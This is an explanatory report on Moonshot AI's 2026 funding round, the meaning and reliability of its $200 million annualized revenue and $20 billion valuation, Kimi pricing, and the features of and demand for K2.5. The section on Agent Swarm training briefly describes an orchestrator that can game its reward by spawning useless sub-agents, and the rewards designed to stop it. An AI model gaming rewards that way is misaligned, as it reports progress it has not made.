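# Moonshot AI's $200 million annualized revenue and its $20 billion valuation

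## What is Moonshot AI, and what was announced in May 2026?

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the AI systems that read and write text. It sells them under the name Kimi, which is both a chatbot for the public and a family of models that programmers can connect to their own software. In May 2026, news came out that investors were putting about $2 billion into the company at a valuation of about $20 billion. Moonshot's revenue had passed an annual pace of $200 million in April.

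### From long documents to open models

Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist, founded Moonshot in March 2023. He had studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google and Meta. The Wire China (2025) lists three co-founders, all Tsinghua alumni: Zhang Yutao, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. Some accounts leave out Zhang. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album, and Kimi is Yang's English name. Moonshot had only about 300 employees in early 2026, according to Cheng in *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*.

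Moonshot released its chatbot, Kimi, in October 2023, and it became known for handling long documents. Every language model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and a long contract or a stack of papers can exceed that limit. The first version of Kimi could take in about 200,000 Chinese characters. Five months later, Moonshot raised the limit to two million, the length of several novels. Kimi attracted many users in 2024 because of this and its AI search, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot AI releases open-source model to reclaim market position* (2025). By August of that year, it ranked third in monthly users on aicpb.com, a Chinese website that tracks AI products.

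Moonshot also advertised heavily. In October 2024 alone, it spent 199 million yuan (about $27 million) promoting Kimi, making it the sixteenth-largest advertiser in China's app market that month, according to Zhang (2025) in *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze*.

In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap, openly available model that works through a problem before answering. Its chatbot reached 35 million daily users within a few weeks without paid promotion. After more than a year of heavy spending, Kimi had only low tens of millions of daily users, according to Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget*. By June 2025, Kimi had dropped to seventh place on aicpb.com.

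Moonshot cut its advertising in February 2025, pausing placements on several Android channels and ending its deals with outside advertising platforms. Zhang's sources said Moonshot had less need to pay for new users because the excitement over DeepSeek was bringing them to Kimi for free. Pandaily, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, instead pointed to an old complaint that each new user cost too much, and reported that the team had decided to return to building the strongest models it could. Kimi's fall in the ranking over the following months casts doubt on the first explanation, but Kimi could have gained users while its competitors grew faster.

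Kimi was closed at first, so people could use it only through Moonshot. After DeepSeek's rise, the company began to publish models openly, as The Wire China recounts. The change was clearest in July 2025, when Moonshot released K2 as an open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. K2's successor, K2.6, has about a trillion of them. Once the weights are published, developers can download the model, change it and run it on their own servers, as Liu (2026) explains of a later Kimi model in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*. News reports often call such models "open-source".

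Giving K2 away is an odd choice for a business, since a customer that runs the model on its own server may owe Moonshot nothing. According to Reuters, an open release lets a company show developers what its technology can do and build a community around the model, including abroad. Moonshot was also partly following DeepSeek. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Princeton University who studies China's technology sectors, told The Wire China that once one leading company had released its model openly, it was safer for the others to follow than not to. Moonshot's engineers said that K2 also relied heavily on DeepSeek's model.

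Moonshot also aimed K2 at different work, promoting it for writing software and for use in agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, choosing and using tools as it goes. The next major version, K2.5, came out on January 27, 2026. It could work from images as well as text, and Moonshot said it could direct up to 100 agents at once on parts of the same job, such as collecting recent research on a topic and putting the results into a spreadsheet. K2.6, another open-weight model with an emphasis on coding, followed in April.

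### How Moonshot sells Kimi

One of the two main ways to pay Moonshot for Kimi is a subscription to the chatbot. It comes in five tiers with different usage limits and includes Kimi Code, an agent for programming tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026).

The other is the API, or application programming interface. A developer's software sends a request over the internet to a model on Moonshot's servers and gets the answer back. A company might use it to sort incoming email, for example, without its staff ever seeing the Kimi chatbot. Moonshot charges the customer for each token in the request and the reply. A token is a piece of text, about four Latin characters or one Chinese character according to The Wire China. The same outlet reports that in September 2025 the price of the latest K2 was $3.10 per million tokens, compared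 with $11.25 for OpenAI's standard model.

A subscriber pays a set price for a period, however much they use the chatbot. API income rises and falls with the number of tokens used, so a sales figure that includes it can rise because one customer had a busy month.

### The deal

LatePost, a Chinese business outlet, first reported on May 6, 2026, that Moonshot was about to complete a funding round of roughly $2 billion at a valuation above $20 billion. Long-Z, the investment arm of Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, was leading the round. It was putting in more than $200 million, only about a tenth of the total, as relayed in etnet's *【ＡＩ】月之暗面將完成20億美元融資，美團龍珠領投出資超2億美元* (2026). The other backers included Tsinghua Capital, China Mobile and CPE Yuanfeng, according to iAfrica.

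A day later HF Capital, a financial adviser to some of the investors, issued a statement on the deal. Bloomberg's *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round* took two figures from that statement: a valuation of more than $20 billion, and annual recurring revenue that had topped $200 million in April. Long-Z confirmed to Bloomberg that it had taken part. Moonshot did not answer Bloomberg's messages. Song's *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion* noted the same day that the round was the company's largest since its founding.

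The word "raised" was premature, because the round took several more weeks to close, which happens when investors hand over the money and receive their shares. On June 8 the deal was still "on the verge of closing", according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026). Only on June 30 did two Chinese newspapers report that it had closed in recent days: STAR Market Daily, relayed in TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*, and Shanghai Securities News, relayed in Wallstreetcn's *ARR破3亿美元 月之暗面估值增至315亿美元*. The two reports contain a nearly identical sentence, so they probably come from a single source and count as one piece of evidence.

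The reported valuation was about $20 billion in early May and, despite the delay, still about $20 billion at the end of June, so April's sales are the natural figure to compare it with.

### What the two numbers mean

A valuation in a funding round follows from the price that the new investors pay for their shares. Pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before their money arrives; post-money valuation is that value plus the new money. Both LatePost and Bloomberg's sources gave the $20 billion as post-money. Subtract the $2 billion, and the investors had agreed that the existing company was worth about $18 billion. Their own stake comes from the same figures:

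$2 billion ÷ $20 billion = 10%

If the $20 billion had been a pre-money valuation, the company would have been worth $22 billion after the deal, and the same $2 billion would have bought about 9% of it. The difference is modest here but grows with the size of the round. A press report that compares one company's pre-money valuation with another's post-money valuation will make the second company look more valuable relative to the first than it is.

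The $200 million is annualized revenue, also called annual recurring revenue (ARR). Companies usually calculate it by multiplying one recent month's revenue by twelve, so $200 million means that Moonshot took in about $16.7 million in a month. The Business Times' *What is China’s Moonshot AI and why is it roiling markets?* describes the measure as "a gauge of its forward-looking sales", which is fair as long as the reader remembers that it only extends one month's revenue over a year.

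The $200 million annualized figure is easy to mistake for monthly revenue. Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding* reported that Moonshot's revenue had reached more than $200 million in April, which overstates that month's sales by a factor of twelve.

The $200 million is what Moonshot would earn in a full year at April's pace, not what it sold last year. Reported revenue, the kind in a company's accounts, covers a period that has already ended, such as a half-year. The two measures are about the same for a company with steady sales, but Moonshot's sales were rising quickly. According to The Standard's *China AI startup Moonshot AI hits US$20 bln valuation after Meituan-led financing*, its annualized revenue went from above $100 million at the start of March to above $200 million in April. One month at each of those rates would bring in about $25 million in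 total.

### A hundred times revenue

Divide a company's valuation by its annualized revenue and the result is a revenue multiple. Investors often use it for young companies, which may have no profit to compare the price with. For Moonshot in May 2026:

$20 billion ÷ $200 million = 100

If sales had stayed at April's level, Moonshot would have needed 100 years to take in $20 billion, the value investors gave it, and that revenue would also have had to cover computing, salaries and other expenses. The investors were paying for growth, but the multiple doesn't show how much growth they expected or how soon.

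The multiple of 100, which is the $20 billion valuation divided by $200 million in annualized revenue, is approximate because the company had passed both round figures by some unstated amount. If annualized revenue was $220 million, the multiple was about 91. If the valuation was $22 billion and revenue was just over $200 million, it was close to 110. Using the pre-money value of $18 billion, which excludes the investors' cash, gives 90. The choice of month makes a far bigger difference. Dividing the same $20 billion by the $100 million in annualized revenue from early March gives a multiple of 200.

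So both figures in the ratio can mislead. The $200 million is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which will match a full year's revenue only if customers keep buying at the same rate. It also includes money that Moonshot must pay its computing suppliers. The $20 billion is based on the price that a small group of investors agreed to pay for about a tenth of the company, applied to the whole.

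## Where does the $200 million figure come from, and what does it measure?

The $200 million figure came from people involved in the funding round. Moonshot is private and has published no audited accounts to check it against. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI* (2026), a profile by a firm that tracks private companies' sales. A confidential filing keeps the accounts out of public view until later in the process.

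### Who gave out the number

LatePost first reported the figure on May 6, saying Moonshot's annualized revenue was above $100 million in early March and above $200 million in April. CnTechPost relayed the report in *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation*.

HF Capital issued its statement a day later. TechCrunch's *China’s Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B valuation* (2026) calls the same firm Huafeng Capital, and Song credits the $200 million to "China Peakedness", which looks like a word-for-word translation of Huafeng. All three names therefore seem to refer to one source, a single adviser.

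According to *Moonshot AI (月之暗面) Completes $2 Billion Funding Round* (Zhang, 2026), Wang Xinyu also gave both figures. Wang is a partner at Long-Z, the Meituan fund that led the round.

Long-Z and HF Capital both stood to gain from a good sales figure. Long-Z had just put more than $200 million into Moonshot, and by June 8 the company was seeking more money at a pre-money valuation of $30 billion, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). At that price, shares that cost Long-Z $200 million in the May round would be worth half as much again on paper:

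$200 million × ($30 billion ÷ $20 billion) = $300 million

HF Capital had clients in the round, and financial advisers usually earn their fee when a deal closes. LatePost and Bloomberg had no known stake in the deal, but they depended on what insiders chose to tell them.

Still, investors normally examine a company's books before they put in $200 million, so Wang was in a good position to know. The figure probably matches something in Moonshot's records. It is much less clear how Moonshot calculated it.

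The $100 million figure has a similar history. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) relays a March report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, which cited people familiar with the matter. Moonshot was then trying to raise up to $1 billion at an $18 billion valuation, so Jiemian's sources may have had the same reason to talk. LatePost and Wang may have been repeating the same internal number when they gave the figure again in May.

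The March figure dates from early in the month, when the last complete month was February. Moonshot therefore either multiplied February's revenue by twelve, which would put that month's revenue at about $8.3 million, or annualized a more recent stretch of days. The April figure could be based on a full calendar month, since LatePost published after April had ended and The Next Web (2026) places the $200 million at the end of the month.

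### From one month to a year

Although there are other methods, companies usually calculate annualized revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve, as Willison (2026) notes in a blog post about Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models.

Anthropic reportedly uses a formula with two parts. In another post, Willison (2026) quotes it from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who had it from a person familiar with the matter:

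(usage sales in the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription revenue × 12)

When sales are steady, multiplying one month's sales by twelve gives nearly the same result as multiplying four weeks' sales by thirteen. Twelve 30-day Aprils cover 360 days, and thirteen 28-day periods cover 364. If Moonshot sold $16.7 million evenly across April, 28 days would bring in about $15.6 million, and thirteen times that is $202 million, compared with about $200 million for April times twelve. February is the exception, because twelve 28-day months cover only 336 days, which makes the monthly method's figure about 8% lower.

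The length of the period matters more when sales are growing fast. Moonshot's annualized revenue doubled in about eight weeks between early March and the end of April. At that pace, the latest week's revenue times 52 is about 13% higher than the latest four weeks' revenue times 13. A company could choose the shorter period and report $227 million instead of $200 million from the same sales.

The word "recurring" suits subscriptions, which continue until the customer cancels. But according to HF Capital's statement, the $200 million also includes payments from API customers, who can stop at any time. The accounts of MiniMax, a Shanghai rival that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, give an idea of how much this can matter. In MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), only $34.1 million of the $116.6 million in revenue came from services delivered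 over a period, such as memberships. The other 71% came from sales booked at a single moment, such as API calls, and would be excluded if MiniMax counted only the first kind as recurring.

Annual subscriptions can distort the figure even more. Sacra lists Kimi plans outside China at $19 to $199 a month in October 2026. Suppose a customer pays $228 upfront for a year of the $19 plan, with no discount. If Moonshot spreads the payment over the year, it counts $19 a month, and the customer adds $228 to annualized revenue. If it counts the whole payment in the month it arrives and multiplies by twelve, the customer adds $2,736.

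Accounting rules require companies to count advance payments as revenue only as they provide the service. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that members pay up front and the company recognizes the fee evenly over the membership period. It recognizes API revenue when customers use their tokens. Payments for services not yet provided appear on the balance sheet as a "contract liability", which rose at MiniMax from $7.5 million at the end of 2025 to $18.3 million in June 2026. Counting advance payments on arrival would therefore have raised MiniMax's revenue for the half-year by about $10.7 million, or about 9%.

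The effect could be far larger for Moonshot. Jiemian reported in March that some business customers had made spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to secure computing capacity after K2.5's release. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that some companies annualize recent bookings (the value of orders placed) instead of revenue. A single $20 million prepayment, counted in full in one month and multiplied by twelve, would add $240 million to annualized revenue. That is more than Moonshot's whole figure for April, so the company probably did not treat these deposits as ordinary monthly sales, though it could have counted part of them.

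A published definition would resolve most of this, but Moonshot, MiniMax and OpenAI do not appear to have issued one. MiniMax's annual report and interim results contain no annualized figure. Anthropic's listing document of October 26, 2026 includes a measure called "Run-Rate Revenue" but leaves the number blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

### Twenty days against a whole year

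In February 2026, sources familiar with the matter said K2.5 had brought in more revenue in 20 days than Moonshot had earned in all of 2025, TechNode reported. Their claim offers a way to check Moonshot's figures. The company was raising more than $700 million at the time.

At the annualized pace of early March, 20 days of sales come to:

$100 million × 20 ÷ 365 ≈ $5.5 million

If the March mark is instead based on February's total of $8.3 million, Moonshot made about $6 million in an average 20 days that month. The 20 days in the claim started with K2.5's release on January 27, and sales were probably lower then. Taken literally, the claim therefore puts Moonshot's revenue for all of 2025 below about $6 million. That is very little for a company that spent about $27 million on advertising in October 2024 alone. By comparison, MiniMax's 2025 revenue was $79.0 million.

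The sources may have been counting cash received. If so, a $20 million prepayment during those 20 days would have raised the total to about $26 million, and the claim could still be true even if 2025 revenue was several times higher than $6 million.

Some of what Moonshot told investors and staff fits the lower figure. The company began earning money from K2 only in October 2025, according to Cheng. This probably refers to paid plans for the chatbot, since Moonshot already had an API price for K2 in September. Cheng also reports that the number of paying users quadrupled within days of K2.5's release. If revenue also quadrupled, Moonshot's annualized revenue just before the release was at most about $25 million, or $2.1 million a month.

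In an internal letter late in 2025, Yang wrote that the number of paying users was growing by more than 170% a month, both in China and abroad, so each month had at least 2.7 times as many as the one before. If revenue grew at the same rate, dividing January's $2.1 million by 2.7 for each earlier month gives about $0.8 million for December, $0.3 million for November and $0.1 million for October. The last quarter of 2025 would then have brought in only about $1.2 million, so the first nine months could have brought in several million dollars before the total reached $6 million.

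This calculation assumes that revenue per paying user stayed the same, which is doubtful because Moonshot was gaining large API customers. It also relies on growth rates that Moonshot itself reported. Independent figures for 2024 or 2025 would be better evidence, but none seem to exist. Sacra's revenue history for Moonshot begins in April 2026.

Very low revenue in 2025 is the more likely explanation because it fits the reported growth without any unusual accounting. The two explanations also differ less than they seem to, since even $26 million would be only a third of what MiniMax earned that year. Either way, most of the business behind the $200 million figure was a few months old.

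### Estimating the first half of 2026

The figures for March and April, together with Sacra's figure of $300 million for June, allow a rough estimate of what Moonshot sold between January and June 2026. The estimate below dates the three figures to March 1, April 30 and June 30 and assumes growth at a constant percentage rate between them. For January, before K2.5, it uses the $25 million pace calculated above.

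| Period | Days | Assumed annualized revenue | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1–26 | 26 | $25 million | $1.8 million |
| January 27–February 28 | 33 | $25 million, rising to $100 million | $4.9 million |
| March 1–April 30 | 61 | $100 million, rising to $200 million | $24.1 million |
| May 1–June 30 | 61 | $200 million, rising to $300 million | $41.2 million |
| **Half-year** | **181** | | **$72.0 million** |

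For March and April, for example, constant percentage growth from $100 million to $200 million gives an average annual pace of $144 million (the $100 million increase divided by the natural logarithm of 2). Sixty-one days at that pace bring in:

$144 million × 61 ÷ 365 ≈ $24.1 million

The half-year estimate depends most on when Moonshot reached each level of annualized revenue. If it reached $200 million on April 1 and $300 million on June 1, and sales then stayed level, the half-year total rises to about $85 million. If February alone brought in $8.3 million, the total rises by another $4 million. The assumption about January hardly matters because so little revenue came in that month. A reasonable range is therefore $70 million to $90 million, with more than half coming from May and June.

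On the same assumptions, Moonshot had earned only about $31 million in 2026 by the end of April, a few days before news of the $20 billion valuation came out.

### Checking the method on MiniMax

MiniMax reported annualized figures in the same months as Moonshot and later published its actual revenue, so its figures can be used to check whether this kind of estimate works. Its management told investors on an earnings call that annualized revenue had passed $150 million in February, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million*. The formal results released for that call on March 2 don't include the figure (MiniMax, 2026). On May 28 the company said that annualized revenue had more than doubled in two months, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax says enterprise client base has grown fivefold in six months* (2026). Sacra's *MiniMax* (2026) estimates that annualized revenue was $100 million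 at the start of the year.

MiniMax did not say what its annualized revenue was before it doubled. The cautious assumption is that it was still $150 million in late March and reached $300 million by May 28. It could instead have climbed to $200 million by late March and then doubled to $400 million. Both versions below assume that sales stayed flat after May 28.

| Period | Days | Cautious version | Revenue | Faster version | Revenue |
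|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1–February 28 | 59 | $100 million to $150 million | $19.9 million | $100 million to $150 million | $19.9 million |
| March 1–28 | 28 | $150 million | $11.5 million | $150 million to $200 million | $13.3 million |
| March 29–May 28 | 61 | $150 million to $300 million | $36.2 million | $200 million to $400 million | $48.2 million |
| May 29–June 30 | 33 | $300 million | $27.1 million | $400 million | $36.2 million |
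| **Half-year** | **181** | | **$94.7 million** | | **$117.6 million** |

MiniMax's interim results, which its auditor, Ernst & Young, reviewed but did not audit, report half-year revenue of $116.6 million. The cautious version is 19% below that total, and the faster one is within 1% of it. The close match is weak evidence because it depends on a guess of $200 million for late March, and other guesses would fit less well. But the cautious version uses the lowest figures that MiniMax's statements allow, and actual revenue was higher, so MiniMax's annualized figures don't seem to have exaggerated its sales.

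Sacra's outside estimate that MiniMax had reached $400 million in annualized revenue by April fits the company's results less well. If sales from January to March at least matched the earlier figures, they made up at least about $33 million of the half-year total. That leaves at most about $84 million for April to June, or about $336 million annualized. For Sacra's estimate to be right, sales would have had to fall after April, and nothing in MiniMax's results suggests that they did.

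Even an honestly calculated annualized figure can be far above a company's recent revenue. MiniMax's revenue in the twelve months to June 2026 was $165.2 million (its 2025 revenue, minus the first half of 2025, plus the first half of 2026). Its annualized revenue in late May 2026 was at least $300 million.

Anthropic's figures give a similar result on a much larger scale. The company put its annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February, $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. If we date the last figure to May 10 and assume sales stayed level after that, the same method gives about $14.6 billion for the half-year. Anthropic's listing document reports $16.3 billion, so the estimate is about 10% too low. One likely reason both estimates are low is that the companies had already passed the round numbers they announced and kept growing after the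 last one.

If Moonshot's annualized figures were low by the same proportions, its revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $80 million to $89 million instead of $72 million. This correction applies only if Moonshot annualized revenue, not payments or commitments. MiniMax's management also knew when it gave its figures that the company would have to publish half-year results by the end of the summer. Moonshot had no such deadline when the $200 million figure came out in May.

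## What were customers paying for, and why did sales rise after Kimi K2.5?

Moonshot's annualized revenue was probably no more than $25 million just before it released K2.5 on January 27, 2026. Three months later it was above $200 million. The company was still selling Kimi subscriptions and API access to its models, but both now used a new model.

### Subscriptions

Outside China, people could use Kimi for free or choose one of four paid plans, most of them named after musical tempos. Moonshot AI's *Pricing details* gives these prices and allowances:

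| Plan | Price per month | Per month, if paid yearly | Agent tasks per month | Agent Swarm uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adagio | free | – | 6 | none |
| Moderato | $19 | $15 | 60 | none |
| Allegretto | $39 | $31 | 150 | 50 |
| Allegro | $99 | $79 | 360 | 120 |
| Vivace | $199 | $159 | 720 | 240 |

An agent task is a job such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. The task counts are Moonshot's estimates for jobs of typical size. An agent task costs 32 cents on Moderato, 26 cents on Allegretto and about 28 cents on the two most expensive plans, so a bigger plan mostly buys more tasks. All the features draw on one pool of credits, which Moonshot meters by tokens and refills each month, according to Moonshot AI's *Membership overview*. A plan is therefore close to a prepaid bundle of tokens.

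The main exception is Agent Swarm, the K2.5 mode that splits a job among many agents. It is only available on the Allegretto plan and above, so a $19 subscriber who wanted it had to pay twice as much.

The paid plans also include Kimi Code, a programming agent that works in a terminal or code editor. AI Hackers, a user guide from soon after K2.5's release, put the $19 plan's allowance at 2,048 Kimi Code requests a week. The plan did not include the API, which Moonshot bills separately. A programmer using Kimi could therefore be either a subscriber or an API customer, so dividing customers by product does not separate developers from the general public.

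In China, the most expensive plan cost ¥699 (about $100) a month in June 2026, according to the price-tracking site Token Plan, almost the same as Allegro abroad. Moonshot has since reorganized its plans, and its *Membership Pricing and Plan Overview* lists Chinese prices from ¥49 to ¥1,399 in October. The new list still has a ¥699 plan with the same yearly price, so the cheaper plans may have kept their prices too. If so, a Chinese customer could already subscribe for ¥49, or about $7, in the spring.

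### The API

The API has no monthly fee. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.5 Pricing* and Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.6 Pricing*:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | $0.60 | $0.10 | $3.00 |
| K2.6 | $0.95 | $0.16 | $4.00 |

Input is the customer's request, and output is the model's reply. Cached input is text that Moonshot's servers have processed recently and can reuse. Caching matters a great deal for agents because an agent resends the whole session with each request, usually with only a few new lines at the end (Cloudflare, 2026).

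Suppose an agent has built up a session of 50,000 tokens. It sends them again with 1,000 new ones, and K2.5 writes 500 tokens in reply:

(50,000 × $0.10 + 1,000 × $0.60 + 500 × $3.00) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.007

Without caching, the same request would cost about $0.032, more than four times as much.

Moonshot AI says customers who can wait for their results pay 60% of the standard price. Alibaba Cloud's *Kimi K2.6 by Moonshot* lists the model in China at ¥6.5 per million tokens of new input and ¥27 per million tokens of output. These prices are within a few percent of the dollar prices, so Chinese API customers did not get a large discount like the one a ¥49 subscription would give.

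### What K2.5 added

The earlier K2 models could read only text, as Willison notes in *Kimi K2.5*. With K2.5's image input, a programmer could show the model a design or a screen recording and ask for the code. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, includes an example in which the model rebuilds a website from a video of it. Moonshot also promoted K2.5 for office work, such as financial models in spreadsheets and documents of up to 100 pages.

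Agent Swarm was the more unusual addition. An orchestrator agent divides a job into parts and creates up to 100 sub-agents to work on them at the same time. Together they can make up to 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches.

The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes how Moonshot trained the orchestrator. Moonshot rewarded it for a good final result and added two smaller rewards. One was for creating sub-agents, because an orchestrator otherwise tends to do everything itself. The other was for subtasks that the sub-agents completed, because an orchestrator can otherwise collect rewards by creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot phased out both smaller rewards during training, so that by the end only the final result counted.

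The training also limited "critical steps", which measure how long the customer has to wait. At each stage of the job, they are:

orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent

If the orchestrator takes one step to hand out 20 searches, and 19 of them take 10 steps while one takes 15, the stage has 16 critical steps. A single agent would need 205 steps to run the same searches one after another. The customer waits for 16 steps but uses tokens for every step of all 20 searches, so Agent Swarm saves time but not computation.

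In Moonshot's tests on WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting many facts from the web, Agent Swarm reached a given accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. *SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, compared models as orchestrators and found that K2.5 kept more agents running at once than any other model but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Running many agents helps only if they don't wait for each other or repeat each other's work.

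Subscribers may not have been able to run the model's maximum of 100 agents at once. Moonshot's price list allows four concurrent Agent Swarm subtasks on the Allegretto and Allegro plans and eight on Vivace, so if each subtask has one agent, no plan offered more than eight at a time.

### How good it was, and at what price

The technical report compares K2.5 with the leading closed models as of January 2026. Scores are percentages, except for GDPval-AA, and higher is better in every row:

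| Benchmark | What it tests | K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | work on the command line | 50.8 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| GDPval-AA | professional work tasks | 41.0 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 35.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert questions | 50.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
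| BrowseComp, one agent | finding obscure facts online | 60.6 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 37.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | questions about images | 78.5 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 81.0 |

K2.5 was close to the best closed models but behind at least two of them in coding, the use that Moonshot promoted most. It did better at research with tools, where Agent Swarm raised its BrowseComp score to 78.4, just above the 77.9 of GPT-5.2 Pro, the more expensive version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Moonshot chose the benchmarks and ran many of the tests itself, using its own software for the bug-fixing test. In the image tests, it counted GPT-5.2's failures to respond as wrong answers, and it acknowledged in the launch post that this probably made GPT-5.2's scores too low.

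Price was the clearer advantage. At the time, the list price for a million output tokens was $3 for K2.5, compared with $12 for Gemini 3 Pro, $14 for GPT-5.2 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference per job was smaller, because K2.5 used more tokens to reach an answer. K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but according to the technical report, K2.5 used 25,000 output tokens per problem and Gemini used 15,000. At list prices, each problem cost 7.5 cents with K2.5 and 18 cents with Gemini. K2.5 cost about 40% as much as Gemini per problem, compared with 25% as much per token.

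Customers with demanding programming work still had a reason to pay for Claude. K2.5 suited large volumes of work that needed a good model but not the best one. The American delivery company DoorDash later used Kimi this way. Its chief technology officer, Andy Fang, wrote in July that DoorDash gave "lower-level work" to K2.6, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

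### Evidence of demand

The earliest evidence came from Moonshot. Besides the fourfold rise in paying users within days of K2.5's release, the company told investors that revenue from abroad had passed revenue from China, as Cheng reported. TechNode's *Kimi's Moonshot AI sees revenue surge* (2026) repeated the overseas revenue claim in late February and described growth in foreign subscribers as particularly strong. Neither report gives the overseas share of revenue or its earlier level.

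Figures from Stripe, an American online payments processor, also show growth but are hard to interpret. Individual subscribers' payment orders for Kimi rose by 8,280% in January and by another 123.8% in February, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi's paying user orders surged by 80 times* (2026). January's orders were about 84 times December's, far more than the fourfold rise in paying users. The most likely reason is that few of Kimi's customers paid through Stripe in December.

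K2.5 was also on sale for only the last five days of January. If those five days produced the whole increase, orders arrived about two and a half times as fast as in February. Either the first rush faded quickly, or orders had begun to climb before K2.5 came out. February's figure, which more than doubled from a base that was no longer tiny, is more informative than January's.

OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent around the clock, brought another group of users. They choose which company's model the program calls. OpenClaw added K2.5 at the end of January, days after the model's release, and advertised it as a way to run the agent for free, as NDTV reported. Tech Wire Asia's *Lower prices are changing how AI agents are built and run* (2026) links the move to the cost of tokens. An agent that is always on can use a great many tokens, so its users have more reason than most to look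 for a cheap model.

CnTechPost credited a wave of OpenClaw adoption in China with helping sales of the Kimi API. Moonshot also released Kimi Claw, a version of OpenClaw that it runs on its own servers for subscribers. GMT8 Press named both K2.5 and Kimi Claw as causes of the sales record in those first weeks.

The first count of OpenClaw's use of K2.5 represented little revenue. On February 3, OpenRouter's statistics showed that OpenClaw had used 17.3 billion K2.5 tokens over the past month (James, 2026, *OpenClaw Platform Drives AI Model Usage to Record Highs*). Those tokens would have cost about $52,000 even if all of them had been billed at the output price of $3 per million, while Moonshot's total revenue in February was perhaps $8.3 million. But OpenClaw had supported K2.5 for only a few days by then, and the count excludes users who connected directly to Moonshot.

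### What OpenRouter covers

Reports on Kimi's popularity often rely on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies through one account. Cheng reported that K2.5 ranked third there soon after its release, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. K2.6 was second by early May, according to AI Directory's *Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B valuation*.

OpenRouter is useful because its rankings are public, while Moonshot publishes no usage figures. But according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), it carries only 1% to 2% of the world's token traffic and attracts developers who favor open models. The rankings leave out Kimi subscriptions and business customers who buy directly from Moonshot. They also count tokens, not dollars, so a free or very cheap model can rank above one that earns much more. Some of the Kimi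 traffic they count runs on other companies' servers, because the model's weights are public.

OpenRouter's usage ranking was a poor guide to Moonshot's sales that spring. In February, MiniMax's M2.5 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, with more than 2.45 trillion tokens in one week, according to WorkOS's *Why MiniMax M2.5 is the most popular model on OpenRouter right now* (2026). But Moonshot's revenue doubled over the next two months.

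### Customers who could not get enough

Large customers' behavior is stronger evidence than the rankings because it involved money. Moonshot limits how many tokens each API customer can process per minute, and the available quota quickly became tight after K2.5's release, according to the Jiemian report that CnTechPost relayed in March. Business customers made prepayments and spending commitments of tens of millions of dollars to get priority.

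Businesses could buy AI elsewhere, so a willingness to commit such sums suggests that they expected to use Kimi heavily. However, the claim comes from unnamed people. If it is true, a shortage of computing power limited Moonshot's sales in February and March, and part of the later growth may have come from new servers that let the company meet existing demand.

### How much was due to K2.5?

Sales were already growing quickly before K2.5. In his letter to staff late in 2025, Yang wrote that overseas API revenue had quadrupled since November, when Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons before it answers. He also wrote that the number of paying users was growing by more than 170% a month. If that rate had continued, the number would have tripled between January 27 and March 1 even without K2.5.

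At the earlier growth rate of 170% a month, a fourfold rise would have taken about six weeks. It happened within days, so K2.5 seems to have brought a sudden jump. Over the whole of February, though, the jump added less to the earlier trend than the headline figure implies. Still, such steep growth rarely lasts, and a company whose model was falling behind would have struggled to sustain it.

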